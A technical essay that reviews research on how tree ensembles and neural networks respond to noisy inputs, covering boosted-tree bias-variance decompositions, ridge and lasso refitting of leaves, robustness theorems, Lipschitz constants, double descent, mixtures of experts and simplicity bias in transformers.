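Cui and colleagues based their main experiment on California housing, a table of 20,640 small districts from the 1990 US census. The outcome is the median house value in a district. The predictors are longitude, latitude, median income, the median age of the houses, population, and the total numbers of rooms, bedrooms and households. The researchers fitted XGBoost models with more and more trees and split the test error into squared bias and variance. (Real data give no way to separate the irreducible error from the bias, so their bias curve contains both.)

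### Noise brings the U back

With a learning rate of 1, the test error fell at first and then rose as trees were added, which is the classic U shape. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curve was not U-shaped, and extra trees seemed harmless, as in benign overfitting.

Cui and colleagues then added normally distributed noise of size 5% to every predictor in the test data and redrew the curve for the learning rate of 0.1. The curve was U-shaped again. Past a certain number of trees, each additional tree made the predictions on noisy inputs worse, although the error on the clean test data did not show this.

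A plausible explanation is that late trees correct small residuals, so they remove little clean error, but each adds new split points that noise can push a district across. Leaving the cross term aside, the noisy error starts to rise once a new tree increases volatility by more than it reduces clean error.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the late trees learned true detail that is too fine for noisy inputs or false detail in places where no district lies. Both could have happened with the California housing data. The districts' latitudes have a standard deviation of about two degrees, so noise of size 5% typically moves a district about ten kilometres north or south, and house prices do differ over that distance. Districts with many rooms also have many bedrooms and households, so independent noise in these columns produces combinations that hardly occur in the data, as it did with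 the two income columns.

An analyst who expects noisy inputs can choose the number of trees on a validation set with added noise instead of a clean one. This should stop the boosting near the bottom of the U-shaped curve.

### Leaves as 0/1 variables

To find out where the extra error comes from, Cui and colleagues rewrote the boosted model as a linear one. Each leaf of each tree becomes a variable that equals 1 if a case falls into that leaf and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trees have $K$ leaves in total, and write $z_k(x)$ for the variable that belongs to leaf $k$. If $b_k$ is the value in that leaf multiplied by the learning rate, the model is

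$$F_M(x)=\gamma_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k\,z_k(x),$$

which is a linear regression on the leaf variables with coefficients $b_k$. (An older method, RuleFit, does the same with every node of the trees. The leaves alone are enough to reproduce the prediction.)

An example loan model has a starting value of 8% and a learning rate of 0.1. Its first tree splits on income at 50,500 and has leaf values of +3 and −2 percentage points. The second splits on debt at 10,000 and has leaf values of −1 and +4. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and little debt has the leaf variables $(1,0,1,0)$ and a predicted risk of $8+0.1\times(3-1)=8.2\%$. If the clerk types 51,000 instead, the leaf variables become $(0,1,1,0)$ and the prediction becomes $8+0.1\times(-2-1)=7.7\%$. The noise changes the leaf variables by $(-1,+1,0,0)$, and the dot product of this vector and the coefficients is the half-point drop in the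 prediction.

Write $\Phi(x)$ for the vector of leaf variables, $\Delta\Phi$ for the change that noise causes in it, and $\hat\beta$ for the fitted coefficients. The decomposition is then

$$\text{noisy error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+E\big[(\Delta\Phi^\top\hat\beta)^2\big]+\sigma^2 .$$

The new part is the perturbation term, which is the prediction volatility from the error identity. The other three parts add up to the clean error.

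The cross term is missing because of the independence assumption, which here means that $\Delta\Phi$ has mean zero and is independent of $\Phi$. For leaf variables this cannot be true. A variable that equals 1 can only stay there or fall, and a variable that equals 0 can only stay there or rise, so the change always depends on the starting value. The authors acknowledge that the assumption fails. Their own results for XGBoost without regularization allow a check of how much this matters:

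| Data set | Noise size | Clean error | Perturbation term | Sum of the two | Measured noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 2% | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Airfoil | 5% | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| California housing | 2% | 0.154 | 0.058 | 0.212 | 0.202 |
| California housing | 5% | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.334 | 0.324 |
| Bike sharing | 5% | 0.159 | 0.059 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Bike sharing | 10% | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.357 | 0.349 |

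Airfoil contains 1,503 NASA wind-tunnel measurements of the noise from aircraft blade sections, with five predictors. Bike sharing contains 17,379 records of bicycle rentals, with twelve predictors such as the hour, the temperature and the season. Cui and colleagues held back 20% of each data set for testing, tuned the models by cross-validation on the rest, and repeated the perturbation five times at each noise size.

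The sum is too high in all six rows, by 0.003 to 0.010, and rounding can explain at most 0.0015 of that. The gap is about 6% or less of the total error, but it can be a larger share of the increase in error caused by noise. On California housing, noise of size 2% raised the error by 0.048, while the perturbation term is 0.058, so the decomposition overstates the increase by about a fifth.

Spurious bumps in the fitted model would explain the direction of the gap, because they make the cross term negative.

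### How the perturbation term grows with the noise

Volatility grows in proportion to the noise size $s$ for isolated jumps and to $s^2$ for smooth functions. The table gives two noise sizes for each data set, so the exponent can be estimated. On California housing the perturbation term grew by a factor of 3.1 while the noise grew by a factor of 2.5, which gives an exponent of $\ln 3.1/\ln 2.5$, or about 1.2. The exponent on Airfoil is also about 1.2. Both are much closer to 1, the exponent for jumps, than to 2, the exponent for smooth functions, as one would expect from trees.

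On bike sharing, the exponent is about 1.7, possibly because many of the predictors take only whole numbers. The hour, for example, runs from 0 to 23 and has a standard deviation of 6.9, so noise of size 5% means errors of about 0.35 hours. If a tree splits at 8.5, a record from eight o'clock crosses the split only when the error exceeds half an hour. That happens 7% of the time at a noise size of 5% and 23% of the time at 10%. With records from more distant hours included, doubling the noise makes crossings 3.4 times as frequent, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.75.

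This is an inference, since Cui and colleagues do not discuss the exponents. Another possible explanation is that they used larger noise on bike sharing than on the other two data sets, and larger noise moves cases across several steps at once. The evenly spaced staircase in the previous section has an exponent of 1.8 between noise sizes of 5% and 10%, without any whole numbers. Measuring all three data sets at the same noise sizes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

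Whole numbers would also explain why noise raised the error least on bike sharing. At a noise size of 5%, the error rose by 35% there, while it doubled on California housing and increased nearly fivefold on Airfoil. Noise of this kind hardly affects a yes-or-no column such as "working day", because the noise would have to reach about half a unit before a tree put the case on the wrong side of a split.

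### Refitting the leaves with ridge or lasso

Once the model is linear in its leaves, an analyst can re-estimate all the leaf values jointly, with a penalty on large coefficients. Cui and colleagues tuned an XGBoost model, then listed its leaves, deleted duplicates and refitted the values. Ridge adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_kb_k^2$ to the training error. Lasso adds $\lambda\sum_k|b_k|$, which removes some leaves by setting their coefficients to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives stronger regularization.

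Some penalty is necessary because ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are more leaves than training cases. The tuned model for California housing had 600 trees of depth up to 6, and so up to 38,400 leaves, for about 16,500 training cases.

Refitting changes the leaf values but not the split points, so noise moves the same cases across the splits as before, and only the size of the resulting jumps in the prediction can change. Refitting therefore cannot correct errors from badly placed splits, which Cui and colleagues call misspecification bias. It can correct what they call in-class bias, which arises when the leaves are suitable but their values are not. Boosting has in-class bias because it sets the leaf values one tree at a time and never revises the earlier ones.

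The results for California housing show the trade-off most clearly:

| Model | Clean error | Error at 2% noise | Error at 5% noise | Perturbation term at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no regularization | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.324 | 0.180 |
| XGBoost, regularized | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.316 | 0.168 |
| Small ridge | 0.151 | 0.199 | 0.318 | 0.173 |
| Medium ridge | 0.155 | 0.194 | 0.295 | 0.131 |
| Large ridge | 0.170 | 0.201 | 0.287 | 0.102 |
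| Small lasso | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.331 | 0.186 |
| Medium lasso | 0.153 | 0.201 | 0.317 | 0.164 |
| Large lasso | 0.179 | 0.211 | 0.305 | 0.125 |

The regularized XGBoost in the second row uses the library's own penalties, which act while the trees are growing. They helped only slightly.

Large ridge lowered the error at 5% noise from 0.324 to 0.287 but raised the clean error from 0.154 to 0.170. Medium ridge seems a better compromise, because it achieved most of that reduction (to 0.295) and barely raised the clean error (to 0.155). Of the eight models, small ridge or small lasso did best on clean inputs, medium ridge at 2% noise and large ridge at 5%. A bank would therefore need some idea of how large its clerks' errors are before choosing $\lambda$.

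Large ridge reduced the perturbation term by 0.078 but the noisy error by only 0.037. Higher clean error accounts for 0.016 of the difference, and the cross term, which the decomposition leaves out, accounts for the remaining 0.025. At 5% noise, the measured error for unregularized XGBoost is 0.010 below the sum of the clean error and the perturbation term. For medium and large ridge, it is 0.009 and 0.015 above the sum. One would expect this reversal if strong shrinkage replaces a function that has spurious peaks with one that is too flat to reach the true peaks, because noise increases the flat function's error by more than its volatility implies. The gap between the measured error and the sum is small for any single model, but it matters when comparing two models.

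The trade-off did not appear on the other two data sets. On Airfoil, a small ridge penalty reduced both the clean error, from 0.032 to 0.020, and the error at 5% noise, from 0.156 to 0.120. Refitting evidently corrected leaf values that boosting had set poorly. On bike sharing, the penalties made little difference. Across all eight models, clean errors stayed between 0.158 and 0.161, and errors at 10% noise stayed between 0.342 and 0.349.

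In the table reported by Cui and colleagues, refits with larger regularization do not always predict better than regularized XGBoost when there is noise, although the paper states that they do. On California housing at 2% noise, the refit with a large lasso penalty has an error of 0.211, compared with 0.201 for regularized XGBoost. On bike sharing at 10% noise, the errors are 0.346 and 0.343. The table allows twelve comparisons (two large penalties, three data sets, two noise sizes each). The refit has the lower error in seven, the same error in one and the higher error in four. Three of those four are on bike sharing, where the differences are tiny.

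They also write that any form of regularization can improve robustness, but it does so only when its strength is well chosen. On California housing, small lasso had a lower clean error than unregularized XGBoost but a higher error at both noise sizes, because its perturbation term was larger.

Ridge clearly did better than lasso on California housing, although the authors decline to say which penalty is better. Medium ridge beats large lasso in every column except the perturbation term. This is probably because lasso keeps few leaves and gives them large values, whereas ridge spreads the same trend over many leaves with slightly different split points. Ridge's predictions therefore change in smaller steps and are less volatile under small noise.

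Even ridge does not directly penalize the volatility of boosted trees, although it does for a linear model whose predictors have independent errors of equal size. Leaf variables do not change independently, because whenever one leaf of a tree loses a case, another gains it. Nor do they change equally often, because a leaf in a crowded region changes more often than a remote one. Suppose ten trees each have a jump of half a percentage point at almost the same income. Together they are about as volatile as one tree with a jump of five points, but the sum of their squared leaf values is only a tenth as large. A penalty on crossings between leaves would have to account for the leaves' positions.

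### What the worst-case theorems establish

Cui and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the penalties. It comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, who imagined an opponent altering the training table $X$ before the analyst fits a linear model. The opponent may change column $i$ by any vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $c_i$, where length means the square root of the sum of squares over all rows. The analyst looks for the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error. Xu and colleagues proved that

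$$\min_\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le c_i}\big\|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\big\|=\min_\beta\Big\{\|y-X\beta\|+\sum_ic_i|\beta_i|\Big\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the table with columns $\delta_i$. The right-hand side is the lasso. (The error is not squared here, but that only changes which $\lambda$ corresponds to which $c_i$.)

Changing column $i$ by $\delta_i$ shifts the vector of residuals by $-\beta_i\delta_i$, which has length at most $c_i|\beta_i|$. The total error therefore cannot grow by more than $\sum_ic_i|\beta_i|$. The opponent can achieve this growth by choosing every $\delta_i$ so that its shift points in the same direction as the residuals.

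This gives the lasso penalty a concrete meaning, because the model is protected against errors in column $i$ of size up to $c_i$. For leaves, though, the protection is rather pessimistic, because the theorem allows fractional changes spread over all the rows in proportion to the residuals. Errors in income can't produce such changes, since a leaf variable changes by a whole unit or not at all. If noise moves 1% of 16,500 training cases into or out of a leaf, that column changes by a vector of length $\sqrt{165}$, or about 13. The theorem also concerns errors in the training data, whereas the clerk's error comes after training.

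For ridge, Cui and colleagues prove that if the opponent may change the table by up to $c\|\beta\|$, the worst-case error is $\|y-\Phi\beta\|+c\|\beta\|^2$. This limit on the noise depends on the coefficients the analyst chooses, so a model with larger coefficients faces a stronger opponent by assumption. But clerks' mistakes don't grow when a bank chooses larger coefficients. The same device would also justify any penalty $g(\beta)$, because if the opponent may change the table by up to $g(\beta)/\|\beta\|$, the worst-case error includes $g(\beta)$. The theorem is correct, but it gives no independent reason to penalize squared coefficients.

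*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) gives a better argument for ridge, in which the limit is a fixed number $\lambda$ for the whole table. The worst-case error is then $\|y-X\beta\|+\lambda\|\beta\|$. Minimizing this gives the same solutions as ridge once the analyst adjusts the strength of the penalty. Ridge thus protects against changes whose total size across all columns is limited, whereas lasso protects against changes limited separately in each column.

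Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show where such equivalences fail. A natural way to describe clerical errors is to assume that no single entry is wrong by more than $\lambda$. With squared-error loss, the worst case under this assumption does not correspond to any simple penalty. It lies between a lasso penalty of strength $\lambda$ and one of strength $\lambda\sqrt n$ for $n$ training cases, which differ by a factor of 128 when $n$ is 16,500. When there is no equivalence, the robust solution may differ from the penalized solution at every penalty strength.

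A model can be robust to changes in its inputs and still be unstable when its training data change. Xu and colleagues prove that methods that favour sparse solutions, such as lasso, cannot be stable in this second sense. If two leaves are nearly identical, for example, a few different training cases may change which of them lasso keeps.

### Training on noisy copies, and shallower trees

An analyst can also add the noise before training. Bishop's explanation of why this helps a neural network relies on slopes, and trees have none. (Even for networks, *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) notes An's 1996 objection that training with noise is not exactly the same as regularization.) But training on noisy copies also blurs the target the model learns, which should affect trees too.

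Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, tried it on simulated data about whether two moving vehicles will collide. There were six inputs and 30,000 training cases. For each of 3,000 test cases, their software checked every point within 0.05 of the recorded inputs, most of which run from 0 to 1. A case counted as robust only if the model classified all those points correctly. This is stricter than a test with random noise, which would usually miss a small region of wrong answers. They then added 25 noisy copies of each training case and fitted the models again. For boosted trees, the results were as follows:

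| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Robust cases | Accuracy with noisy copies | Robust cases with noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 92.7% | 50.7% |
| 5 | 25 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 93.1% | 46.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.5% | 34.4% | 94.6% | 35.7% |
| 10 | 25 | 95.7% | 34.0% | 94.7% | 34.2% |
| 15 | 20 | 95.8% | 34.0% | 94.6% | 33.3% |
| 15 | 25 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 94.8% | 32.5% |

Adding noisy copies to the training data raised the share of robust cases by about six percentage points at depth 5 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. At depth 15 it lowered both. Perhaps trees that deep have enough leaves to fit individual copies near the boundary between the classes, so the extra data make the boundary more detailed instead of smoothing it.

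The left half of the table also supports using shallower trees, a simpler remedy. With 20 trees, going from depth 15 to depth 5 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and raised robustness by 10.5 points, a larger gain than noisy copies achieved at any depth. Depth limits both the number of jumps and the number of predictors that can interact. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) points out that 100 trees have at most 400 leaves at depth 2 and 3,200 at depth 5, and that well-tuned shallow models often predict well enough. However, shallower models are not always more robust. On images of handwritten digits, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found 60.9% of cases robust with 75 boosted trees of depth 5 and 78.8% with 100 trees of depth 10.

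More recent evidence on training for robustness comes from neural networks. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that estimate a quantity such as heart rate or tyre temperature from other sensors. They tried three ways to make a transformer, a type of neural network, more robust: blanking out whole sensors during training, training on adversarial perturbations, and pretraining on simulated sensor faults. With these methods, the transformer matched the most robust models in the benchmark, but each method raised its error on clean data.

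Boosted trees were among the most robust models in that benchmark even without special training. This is consistent with the California experiment, which compared boosted models only with one another, not with networks. The disturbances also differed. Brandt and colleagues corrupted one sensor at a time, by up to three standard deviations, with faults such as a constant offset or a stuck reading, while Cui and colleagues added small errors to every predictor.

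### Averaging the predictions over the noise

One can leave the fitted model unchanged and average its predictions over the possible errors in the recorded values. Each case then goes down both branches of a split, with each branch weighted by the probability that the true value falls on that side. *Indecision Trees* (2022) illustrates this with a dog whose measured height is 22 inches, with a standard error of 2.5. At a split at 24 inches, the "shorter" branch gets a weight of 79% and the other gets 21%. In *Probabilistic Random Forest* (2018), a method for noisy data, each object likewise reaches every leaf with some probability.

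For boosted trees, the analyst can calculate this average without simulation. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it is enough to average each tree's output separately and add the results. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) does such a calculation for ensembles in which no two trees use the same predictor.

Averaging turns an isolated jump of height $h$ at the point $c$ into a ramp, $h\,\Phi_N\big((x-c)/s\big)$, where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the size of the noise used in the averaging. If the noise in the inputs also has size $s$, the volatility falls to exactly $\sqrt3-\sqrt2$, or about 32%, of its value before averaging.

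Averaging reduces the error by less than it reduces the volatility. If the jump is real and the model has put it in the right place, averaging removes 29% of the error that noise adds. On correct inputs, where the original model made no error at the jump, averaging adds as much error as it removes on noisy ones. A bank would therefore gain from averaging if its income records are usually noisy, but lose if they are usually correct.

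No other use of the noisy value does better than this average when cases are evenly spread around the jump. Otherwise, the weights need adjusting. For instance, if very few dogs are taller than 24 inches, a dog that measures 22 inches has more than a 79% chance of being below the split.

### Monotonicity constraints

Lenders often have good reason to believe that risk falls, or at least doesn't rise, as income goes up. XGBoost and similar libraries can impose this as a monotonicity constraint by rejecting splits that would violate it. This limits how many large jumps the predictions can make. If predicted risk can vary between 0% and 30%, it can fall by five points at most six times as income increases, with the other predictors held fixed. Without the constraint, it can rise and fall by five points as often as the model's trees allow.

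*DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a model for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, includes a formal version of this argument. The tree ensembles that satisfy the constraints are a subset of all tree ensembles, so constraints can reduce the ability to fit arbitrary noise but never increase it. This result applies to errors that a model learns from its training data. It doesn't limit the size of a single jump, which matters because one drop of 30 points is more volatile than six drops of five.

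*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) found that monotonicity constraints improved the accuracy of neural networks for images under adversarial perturbations. It is unclear how far this applies to trees and random noise. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that the accuracy of boosted trees fell steadily as they were trained to withstand larger worst-case perturbations.

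The effect of monotonicity constraints on performance with clean data is better known. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public credit data sets with three software libraries. Both versions of each model had the same training data, predictors and search over settings. The constraints lowered AUC by roughly 0% to 2.9%. On the large data sets, the loss was typically below 0.2% and often indistinguishable from zero. It reached 2% to 3% on smaller data sets where the constraints covered many predictors.

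Koklev constrained a predictor only where economic reasoning and the training data agreed on the direction of its effect. A lender has to be just as careful, because a model constrained so that predicted risk never rises with income cannot represent the upward jump at 50,500 that a state guarantee for incomes below that level would create.

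## When larger models are not more sensitive

When Cui and colleagues added more trees to a boosted model of the California housing data, it did worse on noisy inputs. But beyond a certain size, adding parameters makes some neural networks less sensitive to small input changes, even though the larger networks fit their training data at least as closely. Most of the evidence for this comes from measuring how steep the fitted function is.

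### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. For a smooth function it is the steepest slope anywhere. Independent noise of size $s$ in $d$ predictors has an average squared length of $ds^2$, so the prediction volatility is at most $L^2ds^2$.

The true volatility is usually far below the bound, because random noise rarely points in the function's steepest direction. In a linear model, the Lipschitz constant is $L=\sqrt{\sum_jb_j^2}$ and the volatility is $s^2L^2$, a factor of $d$ below the bound. For the two duplicate income columns, the weights $(1,1)$ give a Lipschitz constant of 1.4 and the weights $(11,-9)$ give 14.2, although both models have the same number of parameters.

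A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, however small the jump. The constant therefore can't be used to distinguish a decision tree whose predictions barely vary from one whose predictions vary widely. For this reason, results about Lipschitz constants concern models without jumps, mainly neural networks.

### Double descent in image networks

As a network grows, its error on test data often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit every training label.

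Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, asked whether sensitivity to the inputs follows the same curve. They trained plain convolutional networks and ResNets at widths from 1 to 64, and also a set of vision transformers, to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 3,072 input values each. In the CIFAR-10 experiments they replaced up to 20% of the training labels with random ones. They used a fixed learning rate and no explicit regularization to isolate the effect of model size.

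They calculated the slopes of all the network's outputs at each training image, and from these the largest factor by which the network could multiply the size of a small input change. The root mean square of these factors over the training set is their "empirical Lipschitz constant", $C$. For small random noise and a network with $K$ outputs, the volatility summed over the outputs lies between $s^2C^2$ and $Ks^2C^2$, so with ten classes a moderate fall in $C$ makes lower volatility likely but does not guarantee it.

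The constant rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, in every architecture and data set tested. The convolutional networks reached the threshold at width 14 and the ResNets at width 5. The paper's parameter counts imply that these networks had about 76,000 and 69,000 parameters, compared with roughly 50,000 training images. The largest networks had 1.6 million and 11.2 million parameters, and their constants were smaller than those at the threshold.

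Gamba and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured slopes at test images and at random inputs that looked nothing like photographs, so it is not confined to places where the networks had seen data. However, they measured the slopes of raw class scores and did not test how accurately the networks classify noisy images. The average slope can also be low when a few places are steep, and those places matter more for adversarial perturbations than for random noise.

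### What keeps the wide networks smooth

Training starts from small random weights, which make the network's function almost flat, and the function has to become steeper to fit the labels. A network at the threshold has barely enough parameters to fit them all. Gamba and colleagues found that the slopes of such a network kept growing through a long training run as it slowly fitted the last labels. Wider networks fitted all the labels in fewer passes through the data, and their slopes almost stopped growing after that.

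In nearly every layer, the distance between the initial and final weights, relative to the size of the initial weights, also peaked at the threshold. This supports the explanation that wide networks stay smooth because they can fit the data without moving far from their flat starting point. However, this is a correlation, and other differences between the networks may contribute.

The learning rate matters too. The first layer multiplies its weights $W$ by the input $x$, so a small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in the weights. For a single output this gives

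$$\|\nabla_xf\|^2\le\frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\,\|\nabla_Wf\|^2 .$$

A prediction that barely responds to changes in the first-layer weights also responds weakly to changes in the input, unless the weights are large or the input is small. Gradient descent can't converge to a minimum where the training error curves too sharply as the weights change. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta h$, so the steps overshoot by more and more if $h>2/\eta$. A larger learning rate therefore rules out the sharpest minima, where predictions tend to be most sensitive to the input.

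Extra width may only undo the harm of fitting wrong labels. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Wider networks were more accurate at the end of training, but the best accuracy each network reached during training was about the same at every width. A narrow network stopped early would therefore have been about as accurate as a wide one.

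Wen and colleagues also proved that interpolation can stay harmful in a larger model. They analysed linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes, with the number of parameters a fixed multiple of the number of training cases. If some labels are wrong, the interpolating classifier's error stays above a fixed positive value however much data it is trained on, whereas early stopping brings the error towards zero. Both results concern accuracy on clean inputs, but fitting wrong labels also leaves bumps in the function.

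### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on how smooth an interpolating model can be. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training cases with $d$ predictors so closely that it also fits part of the random error in the labels. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to interpolate, but keeping $L$ near 1 takes about $nd$. A loan table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would need some two million parameters. With 100,000, the bound on $L$ is about 4.5. (These figures leave out the unknown constants and assume that the whole input vector has a typical length of 1. If each predictor has a standard deviation of 1 instead, distances are longer by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/p}$.)

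The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that a given one fits the errors. With many predictors, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all cases. If it was chosen without seeing the data, it can match random label errors only by luck, with probability roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit the errors, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

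Each condition of the theorem supports one of these steps. The first step requires isoperimetry, meaning that every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over the data when $d$ is large. Independent, normally distributed predictors have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Counting the functions requires that small changes in the parameters change the function only slightly and that the weights are not astronomically large. Trees fail this condition because a small shift in a split point moves some cases to another leaf. The law would also be uninformative for trees because their Lipschitz constant is infinite anyway.

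The law bounds $L$ only from below, so having enough parameters is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. If an engineer adds two million parameters to a network by attaching units whose output weights are all zero, the function and its sensitivity don't change. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) describes $p$ of order $nd$ as allowing only the "potential" existence of a smooth fit. Even if such a fit exists, training may not find it.

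The law does not predict where sensitivity starts to fall either. For the CIFAR images, $nd$ is about 154 million, but the slopes in the 2023 study began to fall at around 70,000 parameters.

The requirement can be weaker or stronger when its conditions are not met. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* argues that $p$ of order $n$ may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a lower bound on $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$ for general data within a bounded range. The bound arises because neighbouring cases in a $d$-dimensional box are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and if their labels differ because of random error, a function that fits both must be steep between them. For 100,000 rows, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.8 with 20 evenly spread predictors and 316 with two. Extra parameters cannot reduce this steepness, because it comes from the labels themselves.

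Tables often have yes-or-no columns, near-duplicates and only a few predictors, so they may not meet the conditions of the original law. An analyst can also avoid the law's limit by not fitting the random errors. Early stopping and regularization are meant to prevent such fitting, and a model that uses them may be smooth with far fewer than $nd$ parameters.

### Mixtures of experts

Changing a model's architecture can lower its sensitivity without changing its number of parameters. A mixture of experts consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each input. A dense network uses all its parameters for every input. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares the two designs theoretically, with the same total number of parameters.

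Their theory uses linear models and predictors that come in separate blocks. In a bank's table, one block might describe salaries, another business accounts and another pensions. Each applicant has entries in only one block and zeros elsewhere, but noise affects every column. A dense regression adds up all the columns, so noise in the pension columns changes the prediction for a salaried applicant, while a routed model ignores those columns.

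Take ten equally common blocks with one column each, where the entries in a block have a standard deviation of 1 and the same true coefficient. If both the training and the test data contain noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formulas of Sun and colleagues give these errors as shares of the outcome's variance:

$$\text{routed: }\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{dense: }\frac{\sigma^2}{0.1+\sigma^2}.$$

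Without noise, both models have zero error. At $\sigma=0.05$, the routed model's error is 0.25% and the dense model's is 2.4%, because the dense model takes in noise from ten columns instead of one. At $\sigma=0.5$, the errors are 20% for the routed model and 71% for the dense model.

These figures assume that the router always picks the right expert. A router has boundaries, like the splits of a tree, and noise can push a case across them. Sun and colleagues show that a dense model can do better when this happens, because the routed model relies entirely on an expert for the wrong kind of case. In a synthetic test with overlapping blocks, routed classifiers were still 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate than dense ones, but the experimenters again supplied the correct routing.

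They also tested linear classifiers on the internal activations of T5-small, a language model. They trained the classifiers on clean activations and then added noise with a standard deviation of 2. The scores fell by the following numbers of points:

| Task | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 10.8 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 10.3 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
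| MNLI (inference) | 11.6 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| AG News (topics) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The mixture lost the least on three tasks and the most on AG News. Another table in the paper gives very different drops for the same noise level. In that table, lasso loses 32 points on AG News and the mixtures lose 26 or 27, which reverses their order. The size of the mixture's advantage is therefore uncertain.

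A mixture-of-experts vision transformer was about as accurate as a dense one on clean photographs (84.8% against 84.3%), but much more accurate at the highest level of added noise (59.7% against 46.6%). However, the mixture was given higher-resolution images (384 pixels across instead of 224), which may explain part of the gap. The paper also reports only the parameters active for each image, 114 million for the mixture and 307 million for the dense model, so this comparison does not show how the two would differ at equal total size.

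Routing would help with tabular data only if different predictors matter for different groups of cases and the groups are easy to tell apart even when the records are noisy. If income determines risk for everybody, every expert needs the income column and receives its noise.

### Simplicity bias in transformers

Training often produces a simple function even though many others would fit the data, which is called simplicity bias. Haris and colleagues looked for this bias in language models by measuring how strongly each of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) influences the output. In GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, a few tokens had far more influence than the rest.

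They also used their measure of noise stability as a regularizer. At each training step, the model processes the original text and a copy with some tokens replaced at random, and the regularizer rewards agreement between the two outputs. In one experiment, a small transformer learned modular addition with more than a third of the tokens as candidates for replacement. The regularizer cut the training needed from about 4,500 steps to about 3,300. On ordinary text, the regularized model needed about 75% fewer steps to reach high validation accuracy and stayed stable. Models without the regularizer became less stable as they trained, so simplicity bias alone was evidently not enough to keep them stable. Haris and colleagues did not report accuracy on noisy inputs, so the experiments don't show how much the extra stability improves performance under noise.

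Training on noisy inputs also encourages simple functions, and can do so too strongly. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of random bits. The correct label depended on a few of the bits, but they flipped each bit with some probability before giving the model the string. They then tested the model on strings without errors to see whether it had learned the true rule.

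Transformers succeeded on two kinds of rule. One depends on whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd, and the other on which value most of an odd number of bits have. On the majority rules, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences. But on 3,200 random rules that depended on five to eight bits, the transformers typically failed, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

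This happens because the best rule for noisy strings is often not the true one. Suppose the label is 1 when at least two of four relevant bits are 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.32. If exactly one of the four recorded bits is 1, the probability that the true string had at least two ones is 54%, so the best guess is 1. The best guess is 0 only when all four recorded bits are 0. A model that learns this simpler rule is as accurate as possible on noisy strings, but on noise-free strings it errs whenever exactly one bit is 1, which is a quarter of the time.

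Reed, Marks and Oh described this blurring for smooth functions. Peters and colleagues measured it by a rule's sensitivity, the average number of bits that would each change the label if flipped alone. For random rules on many bits, their formula implies that a flip rate of 30% roughly halves the best predictor's sensitivity.

Simplicity bias can also lead transformers to learn a rule that is less sensitive than the true one. In one experiment, the true rule and a much simpler one were almost equally accurate on noisy strings, and the transformers converged on the simpler rule. They found the true rule when sensitivity was rewarded, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. LSTMs also failed on this task, but because they memorised the training strings.

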